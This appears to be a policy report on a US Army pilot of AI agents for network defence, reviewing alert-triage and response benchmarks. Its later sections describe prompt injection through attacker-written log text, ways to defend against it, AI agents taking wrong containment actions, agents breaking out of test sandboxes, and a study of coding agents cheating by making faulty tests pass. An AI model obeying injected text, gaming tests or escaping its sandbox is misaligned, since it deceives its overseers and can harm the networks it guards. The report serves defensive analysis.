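After President Trump met President Xi in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). No written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Bessent's account doesn't mention network defence, and isolating a clerk's laptop may not count as a military decision. If it does, it might be enough for people to set the thresholds and watch the results, or a person might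 have to approve each isolation.

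## How well can AI agents tell attacks from false alarms?

A detector that is almost always right can still raise mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose the Army's sensors record a million events a day and 20 of them are malicious. A detector that catches 99 per cent of the malicious events and flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones would raise about 20 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of its alerts would be real.

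The classic statement of this problem is Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base rate is the share of all events that are malicious, here 20 in a million, and the fallacy is to ignore it when judging what an alarm means. Let I mean that an event is part of an intrusion, and A that the detector raises an alarm. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that an alarm is real:

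P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

In the example, this is (0.00002 × 0.99) / (0.00002 × 0.99 + 0.99998 × 0.001), or about 0.019. The next table keeps the detection rate at 99 per cent and lowers the false-alarm rate.

| Harmless events wrongly flagged | False alerts per day | True alerts per day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
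| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 20 | 17% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 20 | 66% |
| 2 in 1,000,000 | 2 | 20 | 91% |

Catching more attacks barely changes these shares. Axelsson calculated that, at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 66 per cent of alarms would be real if the detector caught every intrusion and 58 per cent if it caught only 70 per cent of them. A vendor's claim of 99 per cent detection therefore tells the Army very little without the false-alarm rate.

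Axelsson's million records came from an imaginary office with a few dozen computers and two intrusions a day. The Army has not published its own base rate, and McPhail's figure of 1.2 million attacks a day is no substitute, since most of those are probably failed probes. *CORTEX* cites research that found false-positive rates near 99 per cent and industry reports that put them at 40 to 45 per cent. Part of that gap may come from different definitions of a false positive. A rule for odd-hour logins that fires on an administrator working late has worked correctly, even though there was no attack.

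### What a second check adds

An agent that reads alerts has a large advantage over the detector because attacks make up a much larger share of what it reads. In the example, 2 per cent of the 1,020 alerts are real attacks, compared with 0.002 per cent of the original events. The agent can also use context that the detector lacks, such as travel records or a list of planned maintenance.

The detector leaves about 20 real alerts for every 1,000 false ones. A second check multiplies the odds that an alert is real by the share of real alerts it passes on, divided by the share of false ones it passes on. AIDA, the four-part system that Tsegai and colleagues built to sort alerts, passed on 218 of 225 attack alerts and 12 of 1,022 harmless ones, so its multiplier is about 83. A check that did as well on the detector's alerts would leave 19 real alerts and 12 false ones, so 62 per cent would be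 real. To reach 90 per cent, it could pass on only two of the 1,000 false alerts.

This calculation is too optimistic because it assumes that the agent's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 false alerts come from administrators using a tool that attackers also use. If the agent wrongly passes on half of those and 1 per cent of the other 900, it passes on 59 false alerts, and only a quarter of all the alerts it passes on are real. Giving the agent the administrators' work orders would help far more than adding agents that read the same logs, because those agents would probably make the same mistake.

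Different detection methods can miss many of the same attacks. The five standard methods that Tsegai and colleagues tested all missed the same 26 of the 225 attacks. Judging by their individual miss rates, all five would have missed only about nine if their errors had been independent.

AIDA caught 23 of those 26 with the same model and the same logs, so most of the shared errors came from how the agents investigated. A common mistake was to treat an empty search as a sign of a false alarm. One of the standard methods dismissed 98.6 per cent of the attack alerts when none of its searches found a record, compared with 30.3 per cent when at least one did. AIDA made this mistake much less often, partly because it had to search more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before passing one on.

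AIDA's agents could still agree on a wrong answer. In a second simulated attack, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms among 317 harmless ones. It missed the twentieth because its first agent searched for a web address so specific that only the original alert matched. The two agents that reviewed the verdict saw the same limited evidence and agreed with the first. For IRON, a reviewer that can run its own searches would be a more independent check than one that can only read the first agent's results.

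### Tests on real alerts

AIDA's alerts came from recorded attacks on a test network. The largest experiment covered here that used real alerts comes from a vendor, CrowdStrike. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on eight weeks of alerts from Windows computers, tuned it on the next two weeks, and tested it on 42,686 alerts from the week after. Human analysts had labelled the alerts as malicious or benign. The model explains its reasoning before it gives a verdict, and a second model reads the explanation and estimates how likely the verdict is to be right.

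The system classified 82.6 per cent of the test alerts correctly. When it was most confident that an alert was malicious, it was right 98.9 per cent of the time, and it identified 53 per cent of the malicious alerts this way. It was less reliable when confident that an alert was harmless. It would have automatically closed 64.8 per cent of the harmless alerts, but 9.2 per cent of all the alerts it closed would have been malicious. Analysts had said they would accept 2 per cent. The system stayed within that limit during the two tuning weeks but far exceeded it the following week.

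A simpler version that gave a verdict without reasoning stayed within the target, with 1.7 per cent of its confident dismissals wrong, but it could close only 21.8 per cent of the harmless alerts. The performance of the system that was better on paper fell more when the data changed.

Khanna and colleagues also tested general-purpose models, without special training, on 1,000 of the alerts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was nearly always right when it called an alert malicious, but it caught only 47 per cent of the malicious ones. Almost half of the alerts it called benign were malicious. Newer models may do better, but this result suggests that a good general model may not recognise which of the Army's alerts matter.

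The published rates imply that about 61 per cent of those 1,000 alerts were malicious, so a program that labelled every alert malicious would have been right about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 66.6 per cent for Claude. The high share of malicious alerts also makes the trained system's alarms look more dependable than they would be where attacks are rarer. If the whole test had the same mix, the system wrongly labelled about 0.9 per cent of harmless alerts malicious with high confidence. On the 1,020 alerts in the earlier example, of which only 2 per cent are real attacks, about half of its high-confidence alarms would be false.

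An early result from the project suggests that language models may add less accuracy than their explanations imply. When Khanna and colleagues let software freely rewrite the model's instructions, it produced something like a decision tree, with rules such as calling an alert benign if the program was common enough. With these instructions, the untrained model was right about 87.5 per cent of the time on the tuning data. The finished system was right 87.7 per cent of the time. The team rejected the rules because they were brittle and their explanations were useless to analysts. These are good reasons, but the Army should still compare IRON with simple rules before paying for anything more complicated.

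Automation is attractive even with these error rates because analysts are slow by comparison. AIDA took 12.7 seconds to review an alert, and Khanna and colleagues estimate that an analyst takes about an hour. An agent that safely closed only a fifth of the harmless alerts would still save a lot of time, as long as analysts had enough time to review the rest.

Language models have also improved quickly at this kind of work. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 135 alerts and 25 incidents. The team, which included researchers from Canada's defence department, took the incidents from websites that train junior analysts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 clearly beat models from the previous 18 months, especially on the harder incidents, but still left "a lot of room for improvement". The incidents also came with questions to guide the investigation,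 which would be missing in a real intrusion.

### Tests of investigation and response

After deciding that an alert is real, IRON would have to work out what the intruder has touched. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tested whether language models can do this. They attacked ten computers over a real network, using real techniques, and copied the disks. They then gave 23 models the copies and the security software's alerts, and asked each model to reconstruct the attacks and write repair plans. Three other language models graded the answers against 280 checkpoints written by security experts.

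The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.4 per cent. No model found and planned repairs for every problem on even one of the ten computers. The models usually found what an alert pointed to but often missed things that had raised no alert. On average, they scored 75.4 per cent on identifying the intrusion itself and 58.8 per cent on finding the intruder's ways back in, such as a scheduled task that reinstalls a malicious program.

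Every model was worse at planning repairs than at finding problems. Wang and colleagues observed that the models tended to apply the obvious first fix and leave the rest undone. For IRON, this supports isolating a computer and having a technician clean it, as in the clerk's case. It also supports not letting an agent release a computer based only on its own judgement that the intruder has gone.

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four leading models of the time on something closer to IRON's whole job. Each model handled 40 simulated incidents in which an attacker sent a phishing email, used a stolen password, moved to other machines and tried to steal data. While the attack continued, the model had 15 steps to search logs, read emails, isolate computers, block internet domains and reset accounts.

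| Model | Incidents in which it took any containment action | Incidents with at least one wrong containment action | Average step of first containment action | Containment actions taken after checking trusted evidence about the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 | 39.2% |

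All four models identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they often acted against innocent targets as well, taking roughly two wrong actions for every five correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the fewest mistakes, partly because it took no containment action in more than a third of the incidents. GPT-5.2 always acted, usually within the first third of the time available, and in most incidents it cut off or blocked something it should have left alone.

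These percentages would not apply directly to IRON. Barnes planted text in every incident to mislead the models, so they might make fewer mistakes in an ordinary attack. But every incident contained a real attack, so the test could not measure how often a model would isolate a healthy computer when there was no attack. That rate matters more on a network where most alerts are false.

The last column suggests a fairly simple safeguard. Ordinary software could block the agent from isolating a computer until the agent had retrieved trustworthy evidence about that computer. The agent might still misread the evidence.

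Training a model specifically for incident response may also help. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) describes a model that was trained on incident logs paired with response plans and generates several possible actions before settling on a plan. On real incident logs, it produced effective plans 23 per cent faster than leading general-purpose models. The extra speed is useful, but how often a plan disrupts the wrong machine would matter more for IRON.

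### The CAGE challenge

Most earlier research on automated response used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The field's best-known contest is the CAGE Challenge, which uses a simulated network and is organised by the Technical Cooperation Program, a defence research partnership of five English-speaking countries.

The fourth challenge, CAGE 4, was the first to require a team of agents. Five agents each defend part of a military-style network for 500 turns while a scripted attacker tries to spread and simulated users try to work. The agents can analyse computers, remove malicious programs, restore machines from clean copies, set up decoys and block traffic between parts of the network. Each agent can send the others only eight bits of information a turn. The team loses points when users can't work or the attacker disrupts a service,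 so every score is negative and scores closer to zero are better.

Castro, Campbell and colleagues entered the first team of language models (*Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, 2025). The team used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and averaged −2,547 points against several kinds of attacker, while a reinforcement-learning team averaged −493. Against one attacker, the language models did worse than no defence at all. They also took about 104 times as long as the reinforcement-learning team to choose their actions. Together, the language models took around five seconds a turn, which would be acceptable against an intruder who needs 29 minutes to reach a second machine.

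The comparison was not quite fair, because the reinforcement-learning agents had trained on the game, whereas Castro and colleagues deliberately did not tell the language models that they were in a game or how it awarded points. The instructions warned that restoring a computer would interrupt its users, and the models mostly set up decoys instead. The models also sometimes confused one agent's message with another's. Each condition had only two games, and the models are now badly out of date, so the result mainly shows that small language models of early 2025 were poor at this game without preparation.

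A later paper, *Ask the Expert* (Martinez, Satyam and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to help train a reinforcement-learning agent on the first two CAGE challenges, which have a single defender and 13 computers. During training, a small Gemini model occasionally suggested what to do about newly infected computers, and the agent earned a small bonus for choosing a suggested action. The language model was not used after training.

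The agent beat ordinary reinforcement learning in all four combinations of challenge and attacker. The average final score improved from −27.7 to −9.7 in one combination but only from −30.4 to −28.6 in another. Martinez and colleagues argue that a language model is too slow and too hard to trust for live use. The Army is betting on the opposite with Griffin. Speed matters less for IRON than for a simulator, because a CAGE defender has to choose an action every turn, while IRON would need its agents only when an alert arrived.

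A defender that scores well in CAGE can do much worse when the attacker changes. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) tested a leading CAGE 2 defender, from Cardiff University, against slower versions of familiar attackers. The defender mistook one type of attacker for another and used the wrong strategy. In the worst case, its score was 1,982 per cent worse.

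*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) found a similar weakness in the two best-known CAGE 4 defenders. Both lost about six times as many points against an attacker that concentrated on disrupting services. The scores are also a poor measure of false alarms. By one measure, 45.6 per cent of the restorations by KEEP, one of the two defenders, were correct, compared with 65.2 per cent for a simple handwritten rule, but the rule did not score measurably better overall. One reason is that the simulator deducts a point for each order to restore a computer, even when it silently discards the order because the agent is still busy.

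Rice and colleagues know of no defender trained this way that chooses responses on a working network. Dotterrer and colleagues write that moving from a simulator to a real network is hard partly because simulated defenders receive cleaner and more complete information than real ones. Simulated defenders also often have to relearn what existing security tools already do, and usually need retraining for a network of a different size. A language model can at least read alerts from existing tools and a description of a new network, so it suits the Army's mix of equipment better.

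### What the Army's own agents have done

None of these experiments gave a language-model agent authority to isolate computers on a live military network. ARCYBER has some relevant practical experience but has published no accuracy figures.

Al Mollenkopf, the science adviser to ARCYBER's commander, oversees Panoptic Junction, the AI tool that looks for potential threats. Pugh told an industry conference in August 2026 that it "does a really good job of identifying potential threats", according to AFCEA. A tool that finds nearly every attack but also raises thousands of false alarms could fit that description. Pugh gave neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. He wants the tool to act on what it finds, but the Army would need both rates before allowing that.

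Task Force Lexington has described its methods more fully. When Eubank revealed its existence in August, it had eight to ten civilians and service members led by a lieutenant colonel, DefenseScoop reported. The team took about 45 days to create and train agents that copied human workflows. Some do the work of host analysts or data engineers, while others act as a red team, which attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses. The 17 groups that search the Army's network every day include "cyber protection mission elements" and "agentic mission elements". An element may contain several agents, and the total number of agents is not public.

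The agents practise in a sandbox before ARCYBER gradually lets them work on the real network. Lawrence says a human operator checks an agent's work and retrains it before they move to the next task, and that the command relaxes the limits on the agent as the agent improves. Eubank says the agents train "to the same standard that humans get trained". That standard is a sensible starting point, but retraining a model to fix one mistake can cause new mistakes on cases it used to handle well. ARCYBER would need to repeat its earlier tests after each correction, which it wouldn't normally do with a person.

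When Eubank said in October that none of the agents had strayed, he seems to have meant that they had stayed within their limits, not that they had judged every case correctly, since he had already described how the task force corrects their mistakes. How strongly his statement shows that the agents stay within their limits depends on how many tasks they had done. If none had strayed in 300 tasks, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 per cent, whereas if none had strayed in 30,000, it would probably be below about 0.01 per cent.

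The Army has not published how many intrusions Lexington's agents have found, how many false leads they have produced or how long people spend checking their work. It also hasn't named the models they use. Eubank said the command had "purposely" avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of the cost of tokens. That choice could greatly affect accuracy. When Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B, it caught 33 of 54 attack alerts. With Google's Gemma4 31B, it caught all 54 but raised false alarms on 31 of 246 harmless alerts, compared with one when it used GPT-4.1.

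## Could the agents be attacked or cause damage themselves?

An agent that reads the Army's security data and sends commands to its firewalls would be valuable to an attacker who could control it. In August, Sok asked companies to help the Army use agents securely, "so that it doesn't inadvertently increase our attack surface", meaning the places where an intruder could get in or interfere. He said the Army would be worse off than before if it had "a bunch of agents roaming around" and they were vulnerable, according to DefenseScoop.

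The kill switch and undo function would limit the damage after an agent goes wrong. Public accounts of the Army's call contain much less about how IRON should keep attackers from influencing its agents.

### Hostile text in the data

A language model reads instructions and data as one stream of text, whereas most software keeps them separate. This allows prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in the material the model is supposed to analyse. Dotterrer and colleagues describe this as the main unsolved security problem in leading models, because a model has no principled way to tell a command from text it should only read.

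Security data is especially exposed because attackers write some of it. A server may log the web address a visitor requested or the username someone tried, and attackers also choose their file names and the wording of their emails. The intruder on the supply clerk's laptop could give the hacking tool a name that made it look approved by administrators, and an agent that relied on the name might close the case.

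Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, added hostile text to records of attacks in artificial logs. They then asked GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, to classify the records, summarise them or recommend a response. Blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions never changed a classification, but false claims of authority led the model to label 68 per cent of the malicious records harmless when it had no defences. Warning the model that log fields were untrusted data cut this to 15 per cent. Adding a second defence, which restricted the model to a few fixed answers, raised the figure to 33 per cent. Across all tasks and types of hostile text, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 26.6 per cent without defences to 11.8 per cent with the strongest.

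The model was most vulnerable when writing summaries. Text that imitated the log's formatting made it omit or play down the attack in 96 per cent of cases without defences, and in 38 per cent with the strongest defences. This matters for a team of agents because a lead agent or a hurried analyst may see only the specialists' summaries.

Newer models resist prompt injection much better. Anthropic publishes figures for its Claude models, some from tests by the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder covered a model from late 2025 in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and two from 2026 in *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. In a Google DeepMind study from November, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) set a team of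 AI attackers against Gemini and several open models.

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacker's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan | 1 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan | 10 | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding task | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% |
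| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
| Most resistant model in the DeepMind study | 100 tool-use scenarios, outside safeguards off | 150 | 13% |
| Most resistant model in the DeepMind study | 100 tool-use scenarios, outside safeguards off | Full budget | 34% |

The tests differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. But attackers clearly do better when they persist, and the same model can be safe in one job and easy to manipulate in another. A vendor's figure for a web browser or a coding assistant would therefore be weak evidence about IRON.

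The DeepMind test may be the most relevant to the Army, although it didn't involve network defence. Kurakin and colleagues made the attacker's goal a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, because a model may refuse an obviously harmful order even when it has mistaken hostile text for an instruction. Isolating a laptop or closing an alert is ordinary work for a defensive agent, so a model's tendency to refuse harmful orders would offer little protection. Open models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 did much worse than the best Gemini model. If IRON follows Task Force Lexington in avoiding commercial frontier models, the Claude figures may be too optimistic for it.

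In that study, the attackers could see how the target responded. An intruder on the Army's network would see less, but could still learn something from losing contact with an isolated machine. Someone who obtained the same commercial product could also practise attacking it in private.

A common defence is to have a model screen text before the agent acts on it. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 200 hostile inputs disguised as log entries. Screening caught 94.5 per cent, compared with 25 per cent when the same model was just asked to spot them, and it wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless lines. But it raised the median time per request from 0.3 to 14 seconds. Putting a smaller model in front cut the time to 0.18 seconds but caught only 58 per cent. Most of the inputs came from collections of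 requests for forbidden content, so the results may not apply to subtler deception, such as a false maintenance notice.

### Checks outside the model

Defences that rely on the model's judgement have a poor record against attackers who adapt. Dotterrer and colleagues cite 2025 research, with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in which attacks got past 12 published defences with success rates above 90 per cent. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested an adaptive attacker against five defences that had stopped a fixed set of attacks, and four of them weakened.

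Checks in ordinary software have done better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine ways of guarding secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter that checked each answer before release leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The filter's job is easier than IRON's, because it can search for a known password, but there is no list of mistaken isolations to check against.

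*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) studied a problem closer to the Army's. It gave three small open models simulated tools for running a network and put hostile text in the tickets, alerts and chat messages the models read. Without defences, the models took an unsafe action in 82.5 per cent of 240 cases. Better instructions reduced this to between 18 and 26 per cent, and a second check by a model that did not see the hostile text reduced it to 10 per cent.

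The team then added a software check that allowed a configuration change only if a separate record showed approval for that device, tool and patch at that time. There were no unsafe actions in the 240 cases, and all 30 approved changes went through. A complete ban on configuration changes also stopped most of the attacks, but it blocked all 30 approved changes and still let the models look up sensitive details of the network's layout.

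The score was perfect partly because none of the attacks had a valid approval record and the attackers could not alter the records. The result also applies to only part of IRON's work. The Army could require an approval record before IRON installs a patch, but IRON would isolate machines in response to intrusions, which have no change request filed in advance. Before IRON isolates a machine, software could instead check facts that hostile text alone cannot change, such as the machine's inventory entry and whether two independent sensors have reported suspicious activity.

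### Stolen credentials and compromised connectors

An attacker who steals an agent's credentials can give orders without fooling the agent. In May 2026, CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, published guidance on AI agents with the NSA and agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. According to CyberScoop, the guidance recommends that each agent have its own verified identity, use credentials that expire quickly and encrypt its messages to other agents and services. It also recommends that a person approve high-impact actions, and leaves the system's designers to decide which actions those are.

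If IRON's agents shared one account, the logs would not show which of them had sent a bad command, and the Army would have to cut them all off to stop one. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that NIST wants organisations to treat agents as identifiable entities for this reason. The standards are unfinished. In February 2026, NIST was still asking industry in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how organisations might identify their agents and how existing standards might need to change. NIST has since advised organisations to build on the identity standards they already have.

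Even short-lived credentials would need the narrow scope of just-in-time access, because a thief working at the pace Meyers reported for AI attackers could issue 100 to 150 orders in five minutes.

Neither measure stops an agent that has accepted a hostile instruction, because that agent would be using its own valid credentials. Splitting the work would help. The agents that read logs and emails would be unable to change anything, and the component that sends commands would read only a few fixed fields, such as the device number and the proposed action. Hostile text could still cause a wrong verdict, but it could not add a new kind of command.

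Attackers could also target the connectors that World Wide Technology and Crogl are building between agents and tools. According to Dotterrer and colleagues, an attacker may be able to run commands on an MCP server that handles input unsafely, and then collect confidential data or steer every agent that uses the server.

Giving each connector its own credentials would keep a break-in at one from exposing the others. But a compromised connector with a valid identity could still falsely report that a search had found nothing. The Army could catch some of these false reports by rerunning a random sample of searches directly on the tools and comparing the results. It should also watch for flaws in shared software, since Task Force Lexington is already giving its tools to other military cyber organisations, according to Lawrence.

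### Provoking the Army into cutting itself off

An attacker could also trick the agents into causing damage without compromising them. If a harmless imitation of an attack led IRON to isolate healthy machines, IRON would cause the outage the attacker wanted. Koutidis and colleagues include triggering such responses among the attacker's goals in their design, and note that it could also help an intruder move deeper into a network.

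This possibility weakens the case for acting on uncertain evidence. The earlier calculation, which justified isolating an office laptop at 16 per cent certainty of a fast attack, assumed that false alarms are accidental. An attacker who could imitate a fast attack would only need to raise IRON's certainty to 16 per cent to get the laptop isolated, and could then repeat the trick on the next one.

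The limit of 20 isolations a minute in the earlier example would stop a sudden wave, but a patient attacker could still provoke 1,200 in an hour. A cap on the number of machines isolated at the same time would prevent this. With a cap of 200, any further isolation would have to wait until a person released a machine or raised the cap. The Army would also need a lower cap for each unit, because isolating 200 laptops in one headquarters might shut it down, even though the same number spread across the whole Army would only be a nuisance.

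The system that Koutidis and colleagues built similarly limits the number of actions in each cycle and imposes a waiting period before the same rule can act on the same target again.

An attacker could try to use up IRON's cap on isolations without approval by staging fake attacks, then begin the real intrusion when a person would have to approve every isolation. The Army could reserve some of the cap for cases with especially strong evidence. It should also keep the numbers secret, since an attacker who knew them would know how many fake attacks to stage.

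A protected list would leave decisions about critical machines, such as login servers, to a person. Ordinary software can enforce the list, so it works even when an agent is completely wrong. But it would slow the response on the machines intruders most want. IRON could immediately take a smaller step, such as blocking one outside address, while an analyst decides on the rest. The Army would also have to keep the list up to date, because an ordinary laptop can become a field unit's only connection.

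IRON could also give less weight to evidence that is easy to fake. An outsider can send traffic with a false source address, but usually has to break into a laptop to make its endpoint monitor record a suspicious program. An attacker who already controls one machine could still use it to make other machines look compromised.

### Damage without an attacker

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to a defensive tool, CrowdStrike's endpoint monitor for Windows, caused one of the largest computer outages in history. No attacker or AI agent was involved. The update's detection rules required 21 input values, but the monitor supplied only 20, so it tried to read memory it should not have accessed. Because the monitor ran in the core of Windows, this crashed the whole computer. An error in CrowdStrike's checking software had let the update through.

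CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed about 8.5 million computers by then. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. Withdrawing the update did not repair the crashed computers. Many crashed again each time they restarted, and technicians had to fix them by hand.

Of IRON's actions, patching carries the risk most similar to the CrowdStrike outage. A bad patch can stop a computer from starting, and it may then accept no commands, whereas an isolated computer still accepts a command to release it. After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing such updates in stages. The Army could similarly have IRON patch one per cent of the machines first and check that they still work, but waiting an hour for that check during a fast attack would leave the other 99 per cent exposed.

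Agents can also make mistakes that don't cause a crash. Koutidis and colleagues ran three simulated attacks against a live system in which an agent could only choose from a short list of actions and a person had to approve each one. In the first, the agent made 36 correct proposals to block addresses. In the second, it tried to stop a malicious program but named the wrong target, and the software that checks each command's format would have rejected the command. In the third, the attacker was using a valid account, but the agent made four proposals to block addresses and left the account active. Those proposals were permitted actions in the correct format, so the software would not have rejected them.

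In 2026, an OpenAI model attacked the machine-learning company Hugging Face, which Sok called a "reality check." He pointed out that the attack was unintended and that adversaries would try to cause such effects on purpose. Several AI companies have disclosed that their agents broke out of test environments, according to DefenseScoop, so ARCYBER cannot assume that its own sandbox will contain its agents.

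### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work together may also learn from one another to break rules. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, recording each experiment's design and predictions before running it. Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

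The main results come from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which accounted for about 80 per cent of the agents. The table combines several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
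| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheating agent in each network. When honest agents stayed silent, the share that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three more rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was only 12 per cent after the same number of rounds. In a separate experiment, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning if nobody had yet marked the cheat as accepted, but 82 per cent did if the system had already accepted it.

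Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Among agents that went on to a second problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

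A badly chosen target could have the same effect in network defence as the faulty test, though it would not be an exact equivalent. If IRON's software let agents dismiss an alert only after entering a harmless explanation for it, an agent could invent one when a broken sensor had left no evidence either way. The honest course would be to report the lack of evidence and pass the case to a person. Other agents might copy the invented explanation if they read the closed ticket as a precedent.

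That is a guess about how the behaviour would carry over, because all of Vaid's tasks were programming problems and he planted the first cheat in most experiments. The risk would be greatest if IRON's agents shared a case file or searched old tickets, but the Army has not said whether they will. If they do, the Army should test the agents together as well as individually, because the model that cheated 94 per cent of the time after seeing an accepted cheat had seemed fairly honest on its own.

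Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents cannot see. In IRON, analysts could do this by rechecking a random sample of closed alerts before other agents can read the tickets. It would also make sense to start a fresh agent for each case and to give agents a way to report a faulty rule. Rejecting bad work would not be enough, because a third of Vaid's agents cheated after seeing a cheat that the reviewer had almost always rejected. He has not yet tested whether deleting the rejected work would stop them.

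## How will the pilot be judged?

The Army has not published a test plan, measure of success, test site or end date for Griffin. It has said more about how it chose the companies. The missing details matter because the purchasing rules the Army used may let it buy the finished system without another competition if it decides the pilot succeeded.

### From 100 proposals to two companies

The call was open from 20 to 27 August 2026, and companies responded with a short proposal called a solution brief. DefenseScoop reported that the process had three phases, with pitches in the second, and that the Army could limit the pitches to seven companies. The Army received more than 100 submissions. According to Lawrence, it cut the field to ten companies and then to two, but it hasn't said whether all ten gave a pitch. Pugh expected to name the winners by 16 October, but the Army announced Amazon Web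 Services and World Wide Technology in the last week of October. It hasn't said how they divide the $2.6 million.

The Army used a commercial solutions opening, a competition in which the government describes a problem and companies propose products they already have or can adapt. Griffin's call belongs to the Army Open Solicitation, a standing notice under which Army offices issue calls. *Army Open Solicitation* (Lynch, 2025) explains that each call has its own requirements, evaluation criteria and deadline. Griffin's call therefore probably says how the Army would compare proposals, which is separate from how it would test the product.

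The winner of such a competition can get an ordinary contract or an "other transaction" agreement, which is exempt from most federal purchasing rules. *An Offeror's Legal Guide to Commercial Solutions Openings* (Burkhart, McAdams and Beard, 2026) describes a recent change in the law that lets the Pentagon skip the prototype and go straight to a production agreement. The Army doesn't seem to have done that with Griffin, since it calls the project a pilot and a World Wide Technology executive called it a prototype. However, the Army hasn't published the type of agreement.

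If the awards are prototype agreements, the Army could later give the same companies a production contract without inviting rivals to bid. The law allows this only if the companies competed for the prototype and "successfully completed" it. Burkhart and colleagues think subcontractors may qualify too, and that could include Crogl. The $2.6 million pilot could decide who supplies the whole Army, depending on what counts as success.

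Griffin's terms are not public, but those of a similar project are. In August 2026, Army Contracting Command, which also handles contracting for Griffin, issued *Enterprise-wide OT/ICS/FRCS Modernization and Integration Prototype 1.0*, a call for ways to secure the systems that control power, water and buildings on Army bases. Under its terms, an official decides in writing whether the prototype succeeded, using the performance metrics and acceptance criteria in the agreement with the company. The Army may also move a finished part into production before the rest is complete. If Griffin has the same terms, the Army could buy the agents that sort alerts while still testing the ones that act on them. That would be reasonable, because the evidence for sorting alerts is much stronger than the evidence for acting on them.

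Even the full text of Griffin's call might not contain a test plan. The programme office in charge of Griffin described its usual process in *CPE-IEW&S Kicks Off First CSO Solicitation Focused on Electromagnetic Warfare* (Nesaw, 2025). It selects a company first, then works out the scope, timelines and deliverables with it. One of the office's planners said it starts with "a problem, loose requirements and a basic budget". This is a good way to find products nobody in the Army had thought of, but a company may end up helping to write the test it has to pass. The Army should therefore set the pass marks before anyone has seen a result.

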